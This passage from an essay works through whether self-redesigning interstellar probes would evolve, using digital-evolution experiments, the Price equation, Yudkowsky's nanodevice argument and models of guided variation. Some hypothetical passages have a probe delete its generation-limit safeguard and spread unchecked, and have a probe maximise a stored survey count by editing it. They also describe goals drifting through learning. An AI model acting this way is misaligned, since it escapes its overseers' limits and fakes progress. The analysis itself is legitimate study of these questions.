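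Probes would be much less exposed to this kind of scrambling. Programs in Tierra share one memory, whereas probes at different stars could exchange code only if one sent a design and another accepted it. A Tierra program's instructions are also both its body and its description. Ray compares his programs to hypothetical early organisms made of RNA, in which one molecule both stored the information and did the work. A probe could instead keep its description in a separate store, which would change only if some part of the probe wrote to it.

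Ray stopped the scrambling by having the system require each offspring to match its parent, a rule no program could override. More accurate copying would not have helped. For probes, the nearest equivalent is Freitas and Merkle's activation key, provided that only the founders can set it.

### Evolving programs that solve problems

In July 2026, Agüera y Arcas and several of the same colleagues published *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026). They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in Z80 instructions and divided among 32 populations. Each population had a formula to calculate, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n. A program that gave the right answers for three test inputs had a much better chance of running with a partner. Passing the test did not copy the program, so it still needed code to copy itself.

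This experiment does not test whether evolution needs random errors. In each epoch, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. That rate was varied in one comparison, but the paper describes no run without mutation.

They did, however, compare programs that had to evolve their own way of copying with programs that the system copied exactly. Random mutation was the only source of heritable change in the exactly copied programs. In the other group, a program could also alter its own bytes while taking the test, and the changes remained afterward. If it then copied itself, it would pass on changes acquired during its working life, as Laing's self-inspecting machines would.

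The exactly copied programs did better on the harder problems. Each group had 2,000 runs, and both solved the simplest formulas in most runs. For formulas containing n² but no higher power, the exactly copied programs succeeded in over 96 per cent of runs on average, and the others in about 50 to 60 per cent. For formulas containing n³, the exactly copied programs succeeded in 21 to 31 per cent of runs, and the others in 4 to 7 per cent. Exact copying therefore did not hold back adaptation when something else supplied the changes. Part of the advantage was that these programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation, because they did not need to store copying code. A probe that redesigned itself and then copied the new description exactly would resemble this group, except that its changes would be deliberate rather than random.

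The programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes. Cicala and colleagues traced which populations had supplied the ancestors of the programs that solved each problem. At every mutation rate they tried, they found a wider range of ancestors than under exact copying. They conclude that more random noise alone does not explain the extra variety. Their method identifies the last successful population that a lineage passed through, which may not be where the useful code originated.

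The way programs copied themselves also changed. The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could calculate, and the populations solved fewer problems. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copy instruction, which took only a few bytes, and the number of solved problems recovered and then rose further. The experimenters wanted the problems solved, but the programs had no goals of their own. A probe designed to keep surveying planets, by contrast, could reject a faster method of reproduction that left no room for its telescopes.

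## How strong selection among designed variants would be

A probe that copies itself without error can still pass on a redesign. The new variant might stay in a few systems or come to outnumber every other kind of probe, depending on how much faster it reproduces, how many probes adopt the redesign, and how many generations remain before the unoccupied stars run out. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the effect of differences in reproduction from the effect of changes between parent and offspring. A redesign can spread through both, since probes that have it may reproduce faster and probes that lack it may build offspring that have it.

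### The Price equation

George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory in London, derived the equation around 1970. It gives the change in the average of any measurable trait between a group of parents and their offspring. Call the trait z. It could be the percentage of tungsten in a probe's cutting tools. It could also be 1 for probes with a certain redesign and 0 for all others, in which case the average of z is the fraction of probes that have the redesign. Let w be the number of offspring a parent leaves, and w̄ the average of w over all parents. Let Δz be the average z of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own z. Then

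change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

Here E is the average over all parents, and Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is E(w·z) − E(w)·E(z). It is positive if parents with a higher z tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the proof needs only these definitions. A parent leaves w offspring whose average trait is z + Δz, so the mean among all the offspring is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' mean, E(z), gives the two terms of the equation. The first is E(w·z)/w̄ − E(z), which equals the covariance of w and z divided by w̄, and the second is E(w·Δz)/w̄.

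Gardner calls the covariance term "selection" and the Δz term "transmission". In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank 2012), the transmission term covers all change not caused by selection. Redesign therefore belongs in that term, along with worn parts, learned habits and tool flaws that reproduce themselves.

Suppose a population consists of two equally common lines of probes. Probes in line A have z = 0 and leave two offspring each, and probes in line B have z = 1 and leave three. The average number of offspring, w̄, is 2.5. The average of w·z is (2×0 + 3×1)/2 = 1.5, and the product of the separate averages is 2.5×0.5 = 1.25, so the covariance is 0.25. Dividing the covariance by w̄ gives 0.1. If all offspring match their parents, Δz is zero and the mean of z rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting the offspring directly gives the same mean, since three of every five belong to line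 B.

Now suppose half of line A's offspring receive a redesign that gives them z = 1. Δz is then 0.5 for line A and still zero for line B. The average of w·Δz is (2×0.5 + 3×0)/2 = 0.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives 0.2. Redesign therefore adds 0.2 to the mean, twice the 0.1 that selection adds, and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Redesign can also work against selection. If line A is left alone and a third of line B's offspring go back to z = 0, perhaps because they have reached stars where B's design does not work, the transmission term is −0.2. Selection still contributes 0.1, so the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though probes with the trait leave 50% more offspring than the others.

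Parents that reproduce more have more weight in the transmission term, because w multiplies Δz. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, notes that a parent with few offspring adds little to the average change in transmission. Even an excellent redesign does not alter the next generation if the probe that made it never reproduces and no other probes copy it.

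Biologists can often leave out the transmission term because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, so the term averages about zero except in special cases (Nettle 2020, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*). Nettle argues that culture is different because people change what they learn in consistent directions. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five of the previous generation. In one version, simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In a third, complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified them enough to more than cancel that advantage. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs of average complexity look almost identical. For the same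 reason, an observer who saw one design becoming common among probes could not conclude that it reproduced faster.

Some critics think the equation is useless because it is true by definition. Frank quotes the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank and Gardner both accept that it is an identity, but they value it for defining selection and separating it from everything else. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the equation by itself gives only the next generation's mean, and that predicting the generation after that requires the full distribution of the trait. Forecasting the spread of a redesign requires assumptions about how many offspring each variant leaves and how many probes adopt the redesign.

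### Why nanodevices would hardly evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a shortened form of the equation to argue that self-copying nanodevices, machines built with atomic precision, would hardly evolve. He responds to the claim that selection must operate wherever competitors with heritable traits share limited resources by saying that one has to ask how much selection there would be. His version of the equation contains only the covariance, although he notes that it needs a correction if a trait is not straightforwardly inherited, as when better food makes people taller without changing their genes.

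He argues first that nanodevices would vary very little, because their makers could encrypt the replication instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble the whole decrypted text. A commenter on the essay asked why a simple checksum would not be enough. Another suggested that a mutant with a damaged checksum might still work, whereas one with a damaged decryption routine could not read its instructions.

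Assembly errors that reproduce themselves would get around the encryption, but Yudkowsky expects them to make almost no difference to reproduction. He imagines a device that copies itself in 999.99999 seconds when the others take 1,000. After 37 doublings, enough to turn one device into more than 100 billion, the faster line would have grown only about one part in four million more than the slower. Selection depends on the covariance between the error and the speed of copying, which is tiny if either barely varies, even if the two are perfectly correlated.

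There would also be few generations. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the average time for a beneficial mutation to spread through a population as 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's advantage. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Nanodevices that keep doubling would use up the available atoms in far fewer generations.

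Once the devices have used up the available atoms, further selection requires a large fraction of them to die repeatedly and free material for new ones. Yudkowsky thinks sturdy, diamond-like machines would rarely need replacing. If they consumed the Earth, less than one full generation might pass before the Sun died.

He ends with a list of properties that together produce complex adaptations. The table compares them with the properties of the nanodevices he describes and of probes that redesign themselves.

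| Property | Nanodevices copied exactly | Probes that redesign themselves |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Yes | Yes |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | No | Yes |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | No | It depends on the redesign |
| The link between characteristics and reproduction persists | Too little variation for it to matter | Only if the advantage holds at most stars |
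| Characteristics are inherited faithfully over many generations | Yes | Yes, until a descendant changes them again |
| New individuals often make up a large part of the population | Until the atoms run out | Until the free stars run out |
| All this lasts for many generations | No | Probably not, unless probes travel only short distances |

### What designed variation changes

Yudkowsky's premise that there is little variation does not hold for probes that can redesign themselves. Switching from tungsten steel to carbon steel, for example, is a large change in a single generation. A checksum would not prevent such a change, and encryption would prevent it only if the founders let the probe decrypt its description but not encrypt a new one.

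Yudkowsky discusses designed variation in corporations, writing that people supply them with complex, intelligently designed "mutations" of perhaps a thousand bits and that bankruptcy then adds only a handful of bits of selection. He doubts that corporations evolve much, because much of a firm's character comes from executives who cannot be duplicated, so a new company may hardly resemble its parent. His nanodevices copy themselves almost perfectly but have almost no new variation to pass on. Probes that redesign themselves would be able to make deliberate changes, as companies do, and pass them on as accurately as nanodevices.

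It is harder to say how much probes would vary in reproduction. If a flight between stars takes 100 years and a probe then needs ten years to build a copy, a redesign that halves the building time shortens the whole cycle from 110 years to 105. While other probes doubled in number, the variant would multiply by about 2.07, an advantage of 3.4 per cent. If parents keep working, a variant that could build three copies in the time others need for one would quadruple in number while the others doubled.

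A redesign made for one star may also lose its advantage at the next. Suppose probes with tungsten-steel tools leave three offspring wherever they can find tungsten and none elsewhere, while probes with carbon-steel tools leave two offspring everywhere. If a third of systems lack tungsten, both kinds average two, the covariance is zero, and selection favours neither overall. Selection at any one star would still be strong, but it would favour tungsten steel where there is tungsten and carbon steel where there is none. A general improvement, such as a furnace that wastes less heat, would be more likely to keep its advantage from one generation to the next.

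Yudkowsky's points about generations and death mostly still hold when changes are designed. Redesign does not create more stars, and once every star is settled, probes have nowhere to send offspring. Selection needs births, and these stop when expansion ends unless probes wear out or variants start to displace each other.

Parents that survive also weaken selection while the expansion lasts. In the earlier example, each probe in line A leaves two offspring and each in line B leaves three. If every parent survives and is counted in the next population, each probe in line A contributes three members and each in line B contributes four. The fraction with z = 1 then rises from 0.5 to 0.57, instead of the 0.6 it reaches when the parents disappear.

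One commenter doubted that designers would keep Yudkowsky's safeguard at all, because an encrypted device must keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt when its environment changes. The extra work of decryption hardly matters to a probe that spends a century in flight, but the inability to adapt is a serious drawback, since the reason for letting probes redesign themselves is so that they can adapt.

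### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

Yudkowsky's list concerns complex adaptations, but a commenter on the essay points out that selection can have serious effects without producing any. The commenter imagines nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation leaves one nanobot's offspring without a working circuit, they multiply without limit. This takes only one round of selection, and the dangerous variant is simpler than the original. The commenter also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's space colonists, who burn up resources to spread faster. Even if they were very rare at first, they could come to dominate the frontier of settlement without becoming much more complex.

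The same thing could happen to probes with a limit on the number of generations, a safeguard that Ellery proposes. Suppose the galaxy has 10¹¹ stars for probes to settle, and the founders set the limit at 30 doublings, when there are about a billion probes and 99 per cent of the stars are still free. At the twentieth doubling, one probe deletes the limit from its description. It reproduces no faster than the others and has only 1,024 descendants at the thirtieth doubling. But they keep reproducing after every other probe has stopped, and after about 27 more doublings they occupy the remaining 99 per cent.

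This is sorting, and the Price equation shows its limit. If z is the number of offspring itself, and offspring match their parents, the equation reduces to

change in mean w = Var(w)/w̄,

where Var(w) is the variance of w, a measure of how much it differs between probes. In the example of lines A and B, the variance is 0.25, so the average number of offspring rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This is a version of a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it and notes that the average keeps rising until only the fastest-reproducing type from the original population is left. Sorting alone cannot go beyond the best design that was there at the start.

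Cumulative adaptation can go beyond selection among designed variants, but it needs much more time. Suppose a better furnace requires two changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of arising by accident when a probe is built. The first appears once there are a million probes and raises the growth of its line by 10 per cent per generation. By the time the number of ordinary probes has grown from a million to 10¹¹, that line will contain about half a million probes. The second change will have had less than an even chance of appearing in the line by then. If it does appear, it will probably be in the last generation or two, too late to spread.

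A probe that understood furnaces could make both changes at once and pass the finished design to its offspring. Its descendants could keep improving the design, even if selection had no time to make each improvement common before the next. Complex new features could therefore build up quickly, but most of that complexity would come from the designers' work. Selection would mainly affect how common each finished design became.

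Probes that keep changing their designs need not get better at reproducing. Harris models AI programs that design their successors, with humans deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. He replaces random mutation with a branching tree, in which each program leads to new ones and no lineage returns to an earlier program. In this model, fitness can fall towards zero along a chain of programs that each design a slightly worse successor. A program's long-run success depends on what its descendants design, so a program that does well at first can still fail later.

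Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of exact copies of itself. He proves that fitness then approaches the highest value of any reachable program. Exact copying helps selection because a good design can persist while other lineages keep changing. But the theorem concerns what happens after an unlimited number of generations, and probes would have far fewer. Probes might also exchange designs by radio, whereas his programs do not communicate.

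### How many generations are left

If the number of probes doubles in each generation, one probe becomes 10¹¹ in about 37 generations. Ellery's figure is 24 because his probes roughly triple in number each generation. Reaching the first million takes about 20 doublings, so a variant that first appears then has about 17 left (16.6 before rounding).

Suppose the variant starts as a single probe among that million, and ordinary probes double each generation. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage multiplies by 2.2 per generation, and one with a twofold advantage multiplies by four. With the smaller advantage, the ratio of variant to ordinary probes grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, or 4.9 in all. With the larger, it grows by a factor of 100,000 in all.

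A redesign might also start in many probes at once. Thousands of probes with the same description and engineering knowledge could run into the same shortage and choose the same solution, or one of them could broadcast it to the rest. Suppose 1 per cent of the million probes, or 10,000, adopt it.

| Probes that start with the redesign | Advantage per generation | Share after 16.6 generations |
|---|---|---|
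| 1 in a million | 10 per cent | About 5 in a million |
| 1 in a million | Twofold | About 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | Twofold | Over 99 per cent |

The last figure is a little too high. If the variant started with 10,000 probes and quadrupled each generation, the galaxy would be full after only about 12 generations, and the variant would hold about 97 per cent of the stars.

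A rare variant spreads slowly because there is so little variation for selection to act on. Gardner writes the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. When one probe in a million has the redesign, the variance is about one in a million, and a 10 per cent advantage raises the redesign's share of the population by about one ten-millionth in a generation. When half the probes have it, the same advantage raises its share by 2.4 percentage points.

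A single probe's variant can also disappear by accident. Yudkowsky estimates that a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading is roughly twice its advantage, so one with a 3 per cent advantage is lost about 94 per cent of the time. That figure is for a population of constant size, and losses should be rarer while probes are multiplying. Even then, a meteoroid could destroy the only probe with the redesign, though losing one of 10,000 probes that had it would hardly matter.

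The redesign can spread without any reproductive advantage if probes keep adopting it. If 1 per cent of the probes still using the old design switch in each generation, about 15 per cent will have the redesign after the same 16.6 generations. That is three times the share it reaches with one round of adoption and a 10 per cent advantage. In the Price equation, the whole increase to 15 per cent comes from the transmission term.

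When every probe reproduces faster, selection has less time to act. If numbers triple in each generation, the population grows from a million probes to 10¹¹ in about ten generations, and the single variant with a 10 per cent advantage rises from one in a million to fewer than three in a million.

All these figures assume even mixing, meaning that probes of every variant are equally likely to find a free star. Real probes would start out near their parents. A variant that arose deep inside a settled region might leave no offspring, however good its design, because every star within reach was already taken. The same variant at the edge of the expansion could send offspring to unsettled stars, and its descendants could spread across a growing region.

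The number of generations also depends on how far each probe flies. To fill the galaxy in 37 doublings, many probes would have to fly thousands of light years. If each probe went only to stars about ten light years away, a lineage crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years would go through some 10,000 generations. Most probes would soon run out of unoccupied neighbouring stars, but along the moving edge there would be time for small advantages to matter and for improvements to accumulate.

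## What difference foresight makes to selection

How far a redesign spreads can be calculated from how many probes adopt it and how fast they reproduce, without knowing why it arose. Some writers on evolution think the reason matters. In their view, natural selection acts on variants that arise without regard to their usefulness, so a galaxy of probes improving their own designs would be engineering rather than natural selection. This dispute is partly about the word "Darwinian", but foresight also affects how much probes differ from one another, and selection requires those differences.

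### Blind and guided variation

Variation is blind if a change is no more likely to arise because it would be useful. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, describes the experiment that established that variation in bacteria is blind. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate colonies and then exposed each one to a virus. If the virus had prompted cells to become resistant, all the colonies should have contained similar numbers of resistant cells. Instead, some contained many and others few or none, as expected if resistance had arisen by chance before exposure, earlier in some colonies than in others.

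Probes that redesign themselves would produce an even distribution of useful changes across lineages. If a hundred lineages reached systems without tungsten, nearly all of them would switch to tools that did not need it, and they would switch after arriving. This is guided variation, in which learning or design aims at an improvement. Some bacteria come slightly closer to it than Luria and Delbrück's result suggests. Starving *E. coli* cells make more of an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, so helpful mutations are more likely when the cells need them, but harmful mutations are more common too.

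The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1960 paper, and for decades afterwards, that knowledge grows only through blind variation and selective retention. An inventor who goes straight to a good answer is using knowledge from earlier trials, and has to guess beyond that. A probe that replaces tungsten steel with carbon steel draws on metallurgy that its founders' civilisation learned by trial and error, but if it meets an ore nobody has described, it must try things, and many of them will fail. On this view, selection contributes something new only where the probe is guessing.

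The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner replied in *Darwinian "blind" hypothesis formation revisited* (2010) that writers use "blind" for several different properties. A guess can be unjustified, because nobody could know beforehand that it would work, and still be guided, because the guesser's experience makes useful guesses more likely than useless ones. She concluded that human invention is guided in this sense. If "blind" means only "not certain to succeed", then almost any trial-and-error process is blind, and comparing it with mutation explains very little. By her distinction, a probe facing an unfamiliar ore would still produce guided variation.

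### Whether selection needs blind variation

Many social scientists have concluded that because people plan, culture cannot evolve by natural selection. Mesoudi quotes several of them, including the sociologist Ted Benton, who wrote that human agents "act intentionally to produce anticipated outcomes", whereas mutations are random with respect to selection. Gabora (2011) also concludes that natural selection is the wrong framework for culture. The same objection would apply to probes.

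The usual reply is that Lewontin's conditions can be met whatever the source of the variation. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* gives the example of arrowheads, which makers sometimes alter on purpose and sometimes by accident. If people keep copying the more useful ones, the shape is refined over generations either way. Buskes (2013) also argues that neither guided variation nor the inheritance of acquired characteristics makes cultural evolution un-Darwinian.

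In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes explaining why existing variants became common in a population from explaining how they came to exist. Selection explains the spread of a variant in the same way whether a mutation or an engineer produced it. With blind variation, selection also helps to explain the origin of complex designs, by making each intermediate stage common. Designers who can make several changes at once, like the probes with the improved furnace, depend much less on selection to produce complex designs.

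In his 1983 essay *Universal Darwinism*, Richard Dawkins accepted that organisms somewhere might inherit characteristics their parents acquired, but pointed out that most acquired characteristics are injuries and wear. A lineage would improve only if something passed on the good changes and left out the damage. Laing's self-inspecting automata pass on a worn bearing as readily as a better tool. Dawkins argued that only earlier selection could have produced the ability to tell good changes from damage.

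Mesoudi makes a similar case with animals. Rats readily learn to associate an illness with a taste or smell, but not with a sight or sound. This is a good guess about the cause, since food is the likeliest source of a stomach upset, and past selection built it into them. In the same way, a probe's engineering skill would go back to its founders' brains, and those brains to natural selection. This explains well where the skill came from, but it cannot show that selection is still changing the probes. The selection that made their foresight possible might have ended long before the first launch.

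How much selection remains depends on how often the designers are wrong. Mesoudi distinguishes foresight, which is prediction that may fail, from clairvoyance, under which every new design would be right at once and selection would have no role. Thomas Edison, for example, misjudged his phonograph of 1877, which he meant mainly for office dictation and opposed using for music. Mesoudi admits that researchers may pick such stories because they fit the argument, and asks for a systematic study of inventions. Human errors are weak evidence about machines that might simulate a design thousands of times before building it.

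In the earlier example of two equally common lines, selection raised the better line's share by ten percentage points in one generation. If redesigns nearly always worked, so that 99 per cent of probes already had the better design, selection would add only a third of a percentage point. With the same numbers of offspring, selection raises the better design's share most when designers are right about half the time.

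### Boyd and Richerson's model

The standard model of guided variation comes from *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Each learner takes over a trait from the previous generation, moves it towards the value that its own experience favours, and passes on the result. In the simplest version,

new mean = a × old mean + (1 − a) × H,

where H is the design that learners aim at and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of what they inherited. If a is 1, nobody redesigns anything. If a is 0, every probe works out its design afresh and inheritance makes no difference.

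Two lines of probes might inherit cutting speeds of 10 and 30 metres per minute. Both work with similar metal and decide that 20 would be best. If a is 0.5, each probe moves halfway from its inherited speed to 20.

| Generation | Slower line | Faster line | Variance, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 25 per cent |
| 2 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 6.25 per cent |
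| 3 | 18.75 | 21.25 | 1.6 per cent |
| 4 | 19.4 | 20.6 | 0.4 per cent |
| 5 | 19.7 | 20.3 | Under 0.1 per cent |

The term (1 − a) × H adds the same amount to every probe's cutting speed, so it does not affect the differences between probes. The other term multiplies each difference by a. Variance is the average squared difference from the mean, so it is multiplied by a², here a quarter, in each generation. The selection term of the Price equation is proportional to the variance, so selection on cutting speed is about a thousand times weaker after five generations, unless cutting speed starts to matter more to reproduction.

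Guided variation does not slow down when a population lacks variety. If every probe inherits a speed of 30, selection cannot change the mean, but probes that aim at 20 will bring it down to 25 in one generation. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, use this difference to distinguish guided variation from selection-like processes. When people adopt the variant they prefer from those that already exist, they change only how common it is, so they need several variants to choose from.

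*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) uses one table to represent both selection and change from one type to another. Each row shows how many items of each type are produced in the next step by one item of a given type. The paper's example, with invented numbers, is the word "data", which English speakers once pronounced in either a Latin-sounding or an English-sounding way. Each utterance produces five more with the same pronunciation. But each Latin-sounding utterance also produces four English-sounding ones, while each English-sounding utterance produces only 0.1 Latin-sounding ones. The English pronunciation starts at one in a thousand utterances and settles at 86 per cent, although the two are equally good at reproducing themselves. Redesign would spread a new furnace among probes in the same way if probes with the old furnace often built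 offspring with the new one and the reverse rarely happened.

When each type produces almost nothing but its own kind, the table describes ordinary selection, so Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of a broader process they call attraction. Defenders of this view argue that people mostly reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. Acerbi and Mesoudi think that the two approaches differ mainly in focus, while Morin (2016) argues in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that the disagreement is real. Part of this argument does not apply to probes, because people's memories alter a story as they pass it on, whereas probes with error correction would copy a design exactly and change it only by redesigning it.

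Attraction also means that a uniform population is poor evidence of faithful inheritance. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, show that a tradition can persist because people keep transforming what they encounter in the same direction. Similarly, probes that ignored their inherited cutting speed and recalculated it every time would all use the same speed if they faced the same metal and had the same knowledge.

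### When probes aim at different designs

Probes at different stars would have reasons to aim at different designs. Suppose one line settles among stars where a hard alloy is the best material available, so that H is 10, and another among stars with softer metal, where H is 30. Both start with a speed of 20. With a = 0.5, their speeds after one generation are 15 and 25. The gap between them is then 10, and it grows to 15 and 17.5 in the next two generations and approaches 20. Variation within each line still shrinks to a² of its previous value each generation, but the difference between the lines remains as long as the metals differ.

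The lines may also exchange designs by radio. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* uses a continuous relative of the guided-variation equation, intended for inferring how cultural traits changed in history. In it, an inherited trait fades at a rate ρ, local conditions push it towards their own value, and contact pulls it towards the neighbours' value at a rate ξ. If local conditions alone would hold two lines 20 apart, contact narrows the gap to 20/(1 + 2ξ/ρ). When contact is as strong as fading, the gap is about 6.7, and both lines use a compromise that suits neither metal.

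Redesign can also create lasting differences between probes that face the same conditions. Henrich and Boyd (2002) respond to the objection that changes made in transmission outweigh selection in culture, partly by arguing that strong transformation may draw people towards several distinct variants. Suppose that steel tools and ceramic tools both work well and anything in between works badly. Probes would improve whichever they already had, and the population would divide into two distinct types. Redesign would rarely turn one type into the other, so even a small difference in reproduction could decide which became common.

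An observer who could see when each probe adopted a design might be able to tell some of these processes apart. In *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Henrich (2001) finds that learning from the environment alone never produces the S-shaped adoption curves that researchers usually find for new technologies. If 10 per cent of the probes that still lack a redesign work it out for themselves in each generation, the number of new adopters falls with every generation. If the redesign instead starts in 1 per cent of probes and doubles their rate of reproduction, its share rises slowly at first, gains most in the seventh generation, and then levels off. But an S-shaped curve would not prove that the design helped probes reproduce, since probes that copied one another's designs by radio could also produce one.

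### Adaptations that each generation redoes

Redesigns that suit only the local star may also fail to build on one another. Suppose a lineage alternates between hard-metal stars, where the best speed is 10, and soft-metal stars, where it is 30, and each probe moves halfway from its inherited speed to the best one. After a few generations the lineage falls into a cycle. A probe at a soft-metal star raises its speed from about 16.7 to 23.3, and its offspring lowers it to 16.7 again at a hard-metal star. Every probe ends up 6.7 above or below the best speed for its star. The hundredth generation fits its star no better than the tenth, although every generation has redesigned its tools and passed on the change without error.

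However, later generations can build on a general improvement, such as a more efficient furnace. The model with a fixed H does not describe this, because probes stop changing once they reach H. Improvements accumulate when each generation's inventions also improve the design that the next generation aims for.

Reasoning afresh less often may help with this kind of improvement. In the simulations of *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, agents inherited a set of options for each step of a task. Some agents could refine these options by reasoning about how the steps depended on one another, but populations adapted best when intelligent agents seldom reasoned for themselves. For a probe, that would favour keeping an inherited furnace design unless there was a good reason to change it.

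For local problems, probes might do better to pass on knowledge of how to find a solution. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) ran an experiment in which groups of people taught their successors a task. People more often passed on procedures when conditions were stable, and tended to explain which outcomes were valuable and what caused them when conditions varied. A probe could give its offspring the relation between an alloy's hardness and the best cutting speed, and each descendant could then calculate the speed for its own metal in a single step. Because that ability would be heritable and useful everywhere, selection could act on how quickly and accurately probes adapt, even though the adaptations keep changing.

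### Designers' tests and the test of reproduction

Every redesign is tested twice. The probe that makes it first checks, by simulation or trial, whether the redesign serves the probe's own aim. Designs that pass go into offspring, and from then on their numbers depend only on how many offspring they leave. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as similar nested loops, in which a fast inner loop learns efficiently but may learn the wrong thing, while a slow outer loop, such as death or bankruptcy, learns inefficiently but depends on actual outcomes.

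The essay illustrates the waste with a business that receives no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information to divide among millions or billions of decisions. A parent probe would be in much the same position if an offspring never reported back from its century-long flight, because the parent could not tell whether the engine, the shielding or the choice of star was to blame. During that flight, designers could compare thousands of engine designs in simulations. Most improvements to the probes would therefore come from the designers' tests, which could only measure what the designers thought of measuring.

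Suppose probes design two kinds of insulation to keep their telescopes' detectors colder. The designers measure the noise in the detector, find the two equally good and build equal numbers of each. The first kind also keeps the braking propellant cold, so less of it boils away in flight. Eight of every ten offspring launched with it manage to stop at their star, compared with six of every ten launched with the second. If each probe launches three offspring, the two kinds leave 2.4 and 1.8 working offspring on average. After ten generations, probes with the first kind outnumber those with the second by almost 18 to 1. The first kind spreads because of its effect on the propellant, even though the designers didn't choose it for that effect and may never have noticed it.

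A careful designer would look for such an effect, but a single probe might not have the data to find it. With only three launches, a parent whose offspring each have an 80 per cent chance of stopping will lose at least one about half the time. To tell 80 per cent from 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, it would need to follow about 80 launches of each kind. Probes that pooled their reports by radio could collect enough data, but the difference in numbers would keep growing while they waited for the flights to finish and the reports to arrive.

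A side effect can also work against what the designers want. Suppose they accept any design that finds at least 80 per cent of the planets around a star, and three designs pass, using 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the available metal for telescopes. The rest of the metal goes into offspring, so their probes leave 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1 offspring each. If the designs start in equal numbers, after ten generations the one that uses 10 per cent makes up 72 per cent of probes and the one that uses 30 per cent makes up 6 per cent. The average quality of the surveys falls towards the minimum, although every probe has passed the founders' test and wants to survey planets as much as its ancestors did. The average cannot fall below 80 per cent as long as every descendant keeps applying the same test.

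## Whether a probe that redesigns itself can keep its goal

A minimum standard for surveys protects the founders' purpose only as long as every descendant applies it. A probe that can rewrite the software for its furnace could probably also rewrite the software that sets its priorities. Learning might also change those priorities without the probe deciding to change them.

A probe has a good reason not to give up its goal on purpose, because it judges any change by its current goal. A probe built to survey planets will judge offspring that don't survey planets to be a waste of metal. But if its founders built it to maximise a number in its memory, such as a count of completed surveys, it could get the best result by editing the number. The reason also applies only to changes that the probe recognises as changes of goal, and a goal can drift in steps that each look harmless.

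### Goals in a file and goals spread through a mind

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether an institution could pursue one goal for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as a human. They conclude that, more likely than not, such an institution could eliminate any drift that came from inside it.

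Whether a probe that redesigns itself can keep its goal depends largely on how its mind stores that goal. If the goal is in a separate file that the rest of the mind consults when making decisions, the probe can learn about new stars and improve its own reasoning without changing the file, and error correction preserves the file like any other data. But a mind may have no such file. People, the only general intelligences so far, seem to hold their values as a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought. If a probe's mind works like that, learning to handle a new situation can change its goal.

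Forethought points out that error correction does not protect against changes that arise when a program runs correctly and learns something. If such a change altered the probe's goal, the error-correcting codes would preserve the new goal as they preserve any other redesign.

Storing the goal in a separate file does not guarantee that the probe will keep it either, because the probe still has to interpret the file. Suppose the founders wrote "survey every planet" in 2005, a year before astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. A probe that adopted the new definition would skip bodies like Pluto, although the file had not changed. Only the founders could say whether this was drift or a sensible update.

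People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Forethought suggests that evolution built in these responses because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. A probe's designers could leave out hunger, ageing and social pressure, but the probe would still have to respond to new information in order to adapt.

### Checks on a changing mind

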